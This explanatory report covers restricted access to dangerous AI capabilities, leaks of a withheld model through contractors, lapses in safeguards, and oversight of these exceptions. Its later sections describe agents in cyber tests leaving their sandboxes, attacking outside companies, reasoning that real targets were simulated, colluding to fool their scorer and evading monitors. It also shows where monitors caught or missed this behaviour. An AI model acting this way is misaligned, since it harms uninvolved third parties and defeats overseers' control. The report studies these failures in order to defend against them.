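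The team then simulated an attack by retraining each version on about half a million tokens from the missing subject. GRAM resisted the retraining about as well as filtering did. A competing method, meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, did much worse because the retraining restored most of that knowledge. Another method, which trains small add-ons for each subject onto a filtered model, roughly matched GRAM in this test.

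GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers removed half of the labels that identified the subject of the training text. On a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while filtering and the add-ons both scored 0.85 because they treated unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text and learned from them. This may be the most practically important result, since real training data is never perfectly labelled.

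A model with these scores may still have some of the knowledge. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM still scored 0.77 on switched-off topics, and 0.86 after retraining. Filtering gave nearly the same scores, probably because much of what helps a model predict one kind of story can be learned from other kinds.

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without a module fell further behind the ordinary model on the missing subject, which is encouraging. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at the missing subjects than smaller ones. This matters more for safety, because a large model without its virology module could be far worse at virology than the complete version and still be capable enough to help someone dangerous.

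Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of Fable or GPT-6. The experiments measured word prediction, not whether a model could help with a real task, and they didn't cover the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which could weaken the separation. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with useful biology to remove cleanly. A reader on the forum LessWrong suggests in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* that future models could work out the missing knowledge themselves. A model that can search the web might look some of it up. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

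Even perfectly separated modules would not solve the vetting problem. Someone who hijacked an approved laboratory's account would still get access to the virology module, though not the cybersecurity module.

### Who bears the mistakes

The 499 honest people rejected in the invented example would probably come disproportionately from certain groups. Suppose that 1,000 of the honest applicants work alone, for tiny firms or in countries whose documents the reviewers don't recognise. If the developer rejects 30% of them and 2.2% of the other honest applicants, the overall rate is still 5%, so publishing only that rate would hide the difference.

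A reviewer in doubt will tend to favour applicants from a familiar employer, because approving the wrong person could cause a public disaster, while rejecting an honest freelancer rarely makes the news. *Asymmetry by Design* gives major cybersecurity providers as its example of suitable recipients. Favouring these companies also gives them an advantage over smaller competitors.

Nationality can count against an applicant too. Until October, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain vetted American organisations, although hospitals elsewhere run much of the same software and face many of the same attackers. Wybitul warns that relying on certificates that don't exist in every country would exclude legitimate researchers, and recommends manual approval while developers work out alternatives with regional authorities. Verification also links a person's name to their questions, which creates a risk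 of surveillance and leaks. A security researcher who investigates a government's spyware may have good reason to avoid being verified.

Arguably, though, any access requires some gatekeeping. If a developer asks for verification only when its model would otherwise refuse, Wybitul argues, legitimate users can only gain, because they can verify themselves and get an answer or accept the refusal they would have had anyway. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go further, arguing that access should narrow as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. They would keep weaker models open, even to anonymous users, and reserve the strongest for vetted organisations. They acknowledge that restriction has drawbacks, since open models let people work privately, adapt a model to a neglected language and depend less on a few companies.

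Wybitul's argument is sound for one person considered alone. It is less convincing for a small testing firm, which can lose a contract because a larger rival got approved, even though its own access has not changed. The argument also depends on public refusals staying the same, but a developer that can send frustrated users to a vetting programme has less reason to fix a classifier that blocks too much.

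Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or an international standards body to set the tiers instead of the developers. A public body might be easier to challenge, and it wouldn't have large customers to please. But a national institute could easily favour its own country's organisations, so the change might do little for an applicant abroad.

Gatekeeping seems justified for the most dangerous abilities, where the realistic alternative is that nobody outside the company gets access. It is harder to defend for routine work that a better classifier could allow for everyone. In either case, developers could arrange independent testing, as banks must. An outside reviewer could re-examine a sample of rejected applications, sorted by country and size of employer, and publish how many the developer should have approved.

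## How restricted access has reached people who were never approved

Screening applicants doesn't stop people from getting access in other ways. Between May 2025 and April 2026, tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic had not vetted used its models without some of the blocks the public faced. They did paid work for companies that supply Anthropic with training data, and most probably didn't know the blocks were off. In April 2026, outsiders and contractors also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then sharing only with its Project Glasswing partners.

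### Mythos Preview on its launch day

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. It had also written working exploits, including one that chained four browser flaws to escape the layers meant to contain it.

A small group of outsiders began using Mythos the same day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation that revealed this on 21 April. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members collect information about unreleased AI models. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that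 the group worked out where to find the model partly from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Its members reached the model through a contractor's environment and didn't have to break into Anthropic's own systems.

They had been using it regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and reportedly still had access. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment.

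Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks by the group, whose members said they acted out of curiosity. That may well be true, but much of the evidence seems to come from the group itself, which gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. People who show a journalist their access are also unlikely to be typical intruders. A criminal would have kept quiet, and the case might never have become public.

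David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak had been bound to happen, since thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access. The group got in through a contractor, not a partner, but his reasoning still applies. The risk of a leak depends on how many people can reach a model, which may be far more than the number of approved organisations suggests. Lindner also argued that if a Discord group had got in, China must have done so already, but the group's access shows only that others could have got in too.

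### The contractors' access key

Anthropic's August risk report covers what may be a separate leak of the same model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed in April, after an outside tip, that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which pay people to rate and write AI training material, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work.

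The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview running without biological classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. According to a security blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the flaw was in a data-collection platform, and the traffic ran through the supplier's environment, separately from the service customers use.

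Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons. He worries more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model on them. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, which software could collect well within two weeks. But that much traffic should also stand out in the logs, so Anthropic's review had a good chance of catching this kind of misuse.

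It isn't clear whether the Discord group and the contractors were part of the same event. Both cases involved Mythos Preview and a supplier's environment, and both happened in April 2026. Bloomberg's story came two weeks after launch, which matches the two weeks in Anthropic's account, and a call from a reporter could count as an outside tip. The different descriptions of how people got in are also compatible, since someone who knows where to find a model usually still needs a key to use it.

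The accounts fit less well on when the access ended. Anthropic had already answered Bloomberg's questions when the story appeared, yet the group reportedly still had access. If Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of hearing about them, the group was probably using a different route, or Bloomberg's information was slightly out of date. Anthropic also describes the people involved as contractors, whereas Bloomberg described a wider group that had a contractor's help. The Next Web covered both stories without linking them, and neither Mowshowitz nor the security blogger mentions the Discord group when discussing the key.

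If both accounts describe the same event, "a few contractors" leaves out some of the people who used the model. If they describe two events, Anthropic's suppliers leaked its most restricted model twice within weeks of launch.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The largest case began with an internal setting at Anthropic rather than an intruder. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside workers compare the models' answers and try to provoke bad ones. Anthropic kept a setting that turned the classifiers off because its own staff sometimes need to test a model without them, and someone had also applied it to the contractors' traffic.

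About 50,000 people had this access, and they held roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Their employers had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many of these firms could not have screened out even a "CB-1" threat actor. CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two weapons scenarios, in which a model meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the firms, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

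In the month the gap opened, a contractor got an exemption from the same classifiers just by being hired, while Anthropic was vetting by hand every customer who wanted one.

The setting also hid the mistake. Normally, a classifier records each exchange it flags and can pass it on for review. This traffic produced no flags, so reviewers got no warning. The transcripts survived, but Anthropic had to search them afterwards to find out what people had asked.

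The gap closed the same month Anthropic received the tip about the stolen key. One investigation may have led to the other, though The Next Web doesn't report what exposed the gap. The two failures probably made each other worse. The stolen key came from the same platforms, which would explain why Mythos Preview had no biological classifiers when the contractors reached it.

### Searching the transcripts

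Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's staff then read some of them, according to The Next Web's figures.

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
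| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts with no innocent explanation, but it is weaker evidence about red-teaming. A red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous things, so the role would give cover to someone who really wanted the answers, and Anthropic names it as a likely route to misuse. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, or about 8%. If those 30 were a random sample and none showed misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still involve misuse, at 95% confidence. Someone reading those transcripts might not recognise the misuse anyway, because an honest red-teamer and a malicious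 one can type the same question.

The search could also have missed a careful user. Sonnet 5 checked what people wrote, so a series of mild questions that drew out a dangerous answer might not have stood out. Some laboratory questions look harmless unless the reader knows which organism they concern.

Anthropic bases its conclusion partly on the conversations having been short, arguing that useful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But short conversations can add up, and the workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. Although that average doesn't show how often any one person returned, many clearly came back often. Mowshowitz also disputes the premise, agreeing that sustained use is more dangerous but pointing out that a group attempting a weapon may be stuck on one problem that a single good answer could solve.

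### The corrected risk rating

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. The company rated as very low the risk that its models would help someone produce a known chemical or biological weapon. In August it retrospectively raised that rating to low and acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Raising the rating makes sense even though no harm was found, because the rating concerns how likely harm was at the time. Leaving access open to unapproved people for eleven months was a risk. Mowshowitz doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low", so the size of the change is hard to judge.

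Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in August, likewise from very low to low. It attributed that change to how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, so the change isn't further evidence about the contractors.

More worryingly, Anthropic believes the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes often last a long time and affect many conversations. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would suspect they had found a channel the classifiers didn't cover rather than a clever prompt.

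### Suppliers and settings

The Discord group and the key-holders got in through a supplier's access, and the 50,000 feedback workers through a setting. None of them got in by deceiving application reviewers, so rejecting every doubtful applicant to Anthropic's security and biology programmes would not have prevented any of these cases.

The feedback platforms gave tens of thousands of people access to a model with no biological classifiers, relying on whatever checks those people's employers made. The platforms had no equivalent of the seat limits and staff checks that Anthropic now requires for Red Team Access. Anthropic's September system card describes the pay and wellness standards the company expects from such platforms, but that passage doesn't mention security screening.

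In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude models during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to another supplier problem, a misconfiguration in an outside firm's evaluation environment.

Turning the classifiers back on for every contractor would leave some of them unable to do their jobs, because they are paid to test dangerous requests. A developer could instead vet those workers itself and limit their number, as it does with any other exception, and keep the ordinary blocks for everyone else on the platform. Most people who compare two answers about travel plans or computer code don't need a model without biological classifiers.

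The setting had two faults that a developer could fix without knowing anything about its users. Turning off the blocking of suspicious exchanges also turned off the recording of them, although testers who need blocking off rarely need recording off too. The setting also failed without alerting anyone. A developer can check for this by regularly sending each channel a harmless message designed to trigger the classifier. If nothing happens, the classifier isn't running. This test would probably have exposed the gap in days, and it takes far less work than searching 133 million exchanges.

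### Resold and stolen accounts

An approved user can also sell access. Cyber Security News (2026) relayed reports in June that someone had sold access to an unreleased Anthropic model called Oceanus, which the company was supposedly testing with outside red-teamers. Within hours, access was reportedly on sale through a Chinese proxy, a service that passes customers' requests to the real provider. The price was $16 per million input tokens, well above Anthropic's normal rates. Anthropic reportedly suspended the whole group of testers while it investigated.

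The story remains unconfirmed. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* treats it as a rumour and warns that unofficial resellers sometimes substitute one model for another, so the buyers may have paid a premium for an ordinary Claude model with a new label. If the story is true, it is the clearest known case of a vetted person passing on an exception.

The market that would handle such a sale exists. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes account farms that open accounts in bulk, services that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities. Some operators exploit people who hand over their biometric data. Proxies then relay customers' requests through accounts that look legitimate. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts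 for more than 16 million exchanges.

Those were accounts for ordinary Claude models, with the usual refusals. Someone with a fake account and a borrowed passport would find it harder to get vetted access, especially in the tiers that require evidence from an established security firm. The lowest tiers are more vulnerable, because an individual can get in with photo ID and a description of their work, and the grey market already deals in identities.

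Theft of genuine accounts is better documented. According to the blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems and staff. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The blogger doesn't say whether any of the victims had vetted access. But Anthropic can't use this method to protect an approved organisation that is exempt from data retention, because it can't look back over that organisation's requests.

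The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim by one of Semafor's sources that the White House restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this in their discussions of the Fable jailbreak. Both statements could be true, since the White House may have had the suspicion without telling Anthropic.

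### What finding nothing can show

Nobody has publicly tied an attack to any of these leaks. How much comfort this provides depends on how likely an attack would have been to come to light. If *p* is the chance of misuse before anyone looked, and *d* is the chance that a search would have found it, then the chance of misuse after an unsuccessful search is:

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance that someone had misused the access. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 2% if it catches 80% of misuse, but only to about 8% if it catches 20%.

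Anthropic's review of the stolen key's logs was probably closer to the first kind, because it covered a few people over a few weeks. The public evidence about the Discord group is closer to the second kind, because it comes largely from the users themselves. The search of the feedback platforms falls somewhere between the two. It would probably have caught a worker who openly asked how to make a weapon, but a skilled person posing as a red-teamer was much more likely to escape notice.

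Even perfect logs record only what someone asked and what the model answered. A user can save an exploit and try it months later on another network, and the victim may never learn how the attacker got it. A log review that finds no misuse is therefore stronger evidence against misuse that takes many conversations than against misuse that needs only one useful answer.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers abuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, the misuse it describes involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than Mythos. If criminals had been using stolen Mythos access on a large scale, the report would probably have included at least one case. But Anthropic can report only the abuse it noticed, and it learned from outsiders about both Mythos Preview leaks, which may have been the same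 leak.

An attacker might also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to take over an agent that is exempt from the biological classifiers and make it work on a weapon. Anthropic considers serious help by this route extremely unlikely, again because of a lack of known cases. If hijacking agents worked reliably, it reasons, thieves would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and no significant operation of this kind has come to light. The argument has some force, but thieves may not have needed anything so difficult, because they can already get cheap access through fake accounts, free credits and unused quotas.

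By August, when The Next Web published its article, no rival had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Those developers may have checked and found nothing, but they may equally not have looked or have chosen not to say. In February, Anthropic itself published a long risk assessment that didn't mention the feedback platforms, while thousands of contractors were using them without classifiers. So these cases don't show that Anthropic controls access worse than other developers do. A comparison would require the others to publish similar reviews or let outsiders check.

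## Harm done by models running without safeguards

Nobody has publicly traced a break-in to the people who gained access to Mythos without approval. But several break-ins in 2026 came from authorised tests, in which testers gave a model a hacking exercise with its cyber classifiers turned off and the model attacked somebody outside the exercise.

Vetting users addresses the danger that they will misuse a model's answers. This makes sense for a chatbot, because an exploit it writes does nothing until someone runs it. But an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, can also run the exploit. Removing an agent's safeguards therefore changes what it may do by itself as well as what users can get from it, and vetting users doesn't prevent harm from the agent's own actions.

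### Tests that reached real systems

In July, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could write exploits. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, and the agents lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

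The agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another organisation and an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents from the same evaluation scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI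 rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in 141,006 test runs. All three occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The security firm Irregular had built the environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, although Claude's prompt stated that they had no internet access. The models ran without classifiers or misuse monitoring but kept their safety training.

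Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it during the hour or so it was available. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed the break-in.

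In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that the search had missed. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried to give up, but a faulty command kept the run going, and the model eventually broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

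The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, to match what a capable human attacker would have, and ran them with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

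Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, although both models had their classifiers off. Some of this gap may be chance, but the models probably also differ in a way that reviewing only the customer would not reveal.

Anthropic's first three cases came from six runs, about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. This rate isn't comparable with AISI's because the models and exercises differed, and Anthropic's low rate gives little reassurance about running Mythos 5 on a hard task with an open connection. The software company Hexnode reports that OpenAI disclosed another case on 4 August, in which a misconfigured test let a model exploit a real website. METR (2026), however, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

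### Why the agents left the exercise

In July, Anthropic thought its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Anthropic now describes three problems. Containment was weak because it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The models also showed motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless, willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

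The best evidence of motivated reasoning comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic took the results the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

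Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real but treated it as within the scope of the exercise, so further proof that it was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

Motivated reasoning about simulations explains less of what happened at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their tests, and to help the other agents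 do so. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information, but the investigators report no important redactions beyond those they mention.

Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The evaluation's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing and exploiting its surroundings.

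To test whether flawed training could explain what Mythos 5 did, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that a model could pass by cheating. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models Anthropic tested did so. This suggests that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause in Mythos 5's case.

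### What the missing safeguards would have done

Anthropic claimed in July that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all three of its original cases. In September it published tests of that claim. The cyber classifiers stopped every case, but they fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a well-behaved model just as quickly. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each case, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers can recognise hacking, but these results don't show that they can distinguish a permitted target from an unauthorised one.

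Anthropic also tested two tools better suited to catching a misbehaving agent. Auto mode, a feature of its coding agent, checks each action before it runs. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the case |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
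| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the case, probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The monitor did so badly on Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the model's actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor's flag rate rose to about 50%.

Outsiders can't fully test Anthropic's claim without the logs. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others, initially to protect the victims. METR signed an agreement to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR had apparently published no findings by early December.

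OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own production classifiers. It also found, in preliminary experiments, that its models compromised outside systems at less than 1% of the original rate when run with the normal set-up and standing instructions of its coding product. These instructions tell a model to stay within bounds, whereas a cyber classifier blocks hacking altogether. A developer can therefore lift the block on hacking and still restrict where an agent may hack.

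### Conditions for evaluators and partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them and asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices.

By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox connected only to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four cases. But OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated, and they found a previously unknown flaw.

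Before the evaluation, the tester should confirm that the exercise has a solution and have the model try to escape the test environment under close human supervision. Confirming a solution rules out impossible tasks. A failed escape attempt is weaker evidence that the environment is secure, because the model may find a way out on a later run, and some evaluations have thousands of runs.

The prompt must also state the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to assume real websites are simulated. Anthropic's replays show that stating the scope helps, but the effect can fade. A reminder given to Mythos 5 immediately before its next action stopped it 90% of the time, but one given three turns earlier stopped it only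 40% of the time. The runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. An instruction given at the start might remain more effective than one given after the model has settled on a plan, but a tester shouldn't rely on it alone.

During the run, a monitor given the exercise's scope must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person to any violation and end the run. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Because Anthropic built them after the incidents, this is limited evidence that they would catch the next failure, which may look different.

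Monitoring helps only if people act on its alerts. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI is also adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require a justification for internet access.

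These measures should make a repeat much less likely, but they don't remove the tendency that caused the harm. In simulated exercises that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Opus 5 in 31%. The newer models did this only after correctly writing that the environment was fake, so the figures may overstate the danger.

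The measures also suit laboratories better than customers. A penetration tester is paid to attack a client's live network, so the tester cannot seal the agent off from real systems. The main remaining protections are a stated scope and monitoring, and if the agent gets the scope wrong, it may attack a company that never agreed to the test. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Approval for those partners should consider how they will confine and monitor the agent as well as who they are.

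### Testing with the safeguards on

Leaving the classifiers on would almost certainly have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, but the tests would then have measured the classifiers instead of the model's abilities. A tester who counted blocked runs as failures by the model would badly underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do.

Tests without enough containment can also produce misleading scores. An agent that finds the answer online or tampers with the scoring may get credit for an exploit it couldn't write. A sealed environment with solvable tasks protects outsiders and makes the score more accurate. The main drawback is that tests of whole operations become less realistic, because an attacker can look things up online and download tools, and a sealed agent can't. Testers can restore some realism by putting approved tools inside the sandbox or allowing connections only to named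 sites.

Instructions to stay in scope might also make a model more cautious and lower its score. A developer could check this by running the same solvable tasks in a sealed environment with and without those instructions. If the scores are close, there is little reason to leave the instructions out.

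## Who outside the company can check these exceptions

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies responsible. Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models without biological classifiers, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face. Public accountability requires more than a company's willingness to confess. For exceptions to refusals, it comes down to four tests:

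- whether the rules for granting exceptions are public
- whether someone outside the company knows who holds them
- whether a refused applicant can appeal
- whether anyone outside can force the company to correct a mistake

### How the programmes measure up

Anthropic's security programme has good public rules. Applicants can read what evidence each tier requires, how many people may use it and what remains forbidden. But Anthropic warns that having the listed evidence for Red Team Access doesn't guarantee approval, so a firm can learn from the criteria what to send but not what decision to expect. OpenAI's criteria leave more to the reviewer's judgement. The published rules are least detailed for helpful-only models, which refuse the least.

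Neither company seems to publish a full list of who has its exceptions, so outsiders learn the names piecemeal. They learned of NATO's access to Mythos Preview, for instance, from the press. Some holders announce their own access, as the security company Secure.com did in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. It also offered what it called the first public map of how the industry uses this access, though a vendor's map will probably miss organisations that prefer to keep their access private.

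Anthropic's rules don't mention an appeal. Applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends for those with stronger evidence or changed circumstances. This helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but it is less useful to one that thinks the reviewer misjudged good evidence, because the new application goes back to the same company.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" only if it sees a policy violation, but Anthropic also decides whether a violation has occurred. No outside body seems to have a routine way to overturn that decision, or a decision to approve someone who should have been refused.

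### Reports, reviewers and letters

Anthropic's August risk report shows that voluntary disclosure can reveal embarrassing facts, including the need to correct an earlier risk rating. Still, the company chooses much of what to investigate and what to remove before publication. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows developers to redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted records for five years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. Those records should give a later investigator information that the public can't see.

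To judge an exception, a reader needs test results for the same model with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies and outside evaluators often test a model either with or without safeguards, but rarely both ways. Without both results, nobody can tell how much more an approved customer can do than an ordinary user.

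Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, had the power to seek an outside review of the August report but did not. The trustees may have had good reasons, but customers and members of the public had no way to make them seek one.

METR's review of the break-ins during tests is more thorough because METR has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. But METR isn't checking which customers Anthropic approves or rejects, and it can't order the company to change anything.

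On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about the same break-ins. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures and the one to Anthropic had 22, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. The questions to Anthropic, published by Casar's office, included when it could have halted each incident, whether anyone had warned it, and whether it used the same models internally for other purposes.

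Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI a week later. On 2 September, Casar called both answers insufficient because neither company had released the logs he requested. In his letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not fully answered most of his questions. He particularly wanted to know how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether Anthropic had told anyone. He also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He gave the company until 15 September to answer and asked it to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

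Casar's objection about the logs was sound because outsiders needed them to test Anthropic's claim about its production safeguards. Later that month, Anthropic published results from some of the experiments he had asked about. The letters may have helped, although the company had already promised to investigate further.

But a letter from individual members can't compel a company to produce documents the way a committee can, and Democrats don't control the House. The members also sought a hearing with the companies' chief executives, which depended on the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. In August, The Next Web found no sign that they had persuaded him.

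### What Europe requires for evaluators

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice sets unusually specific terms for outside access to helpful-only models. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 3.5, companies that sign the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market. They must also provide the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented with regard to the systemic risk", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Code's example is "the helpful-only model version, if it exists". Systemic risks include help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

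The words "if it exists" allow a company not to make a helpful-only model at all. They are also in tension with retiring such models quickly to reduce the risk of theft, since a developer that has deleted its copy may be able to offer only a model with its classifiers turned off.

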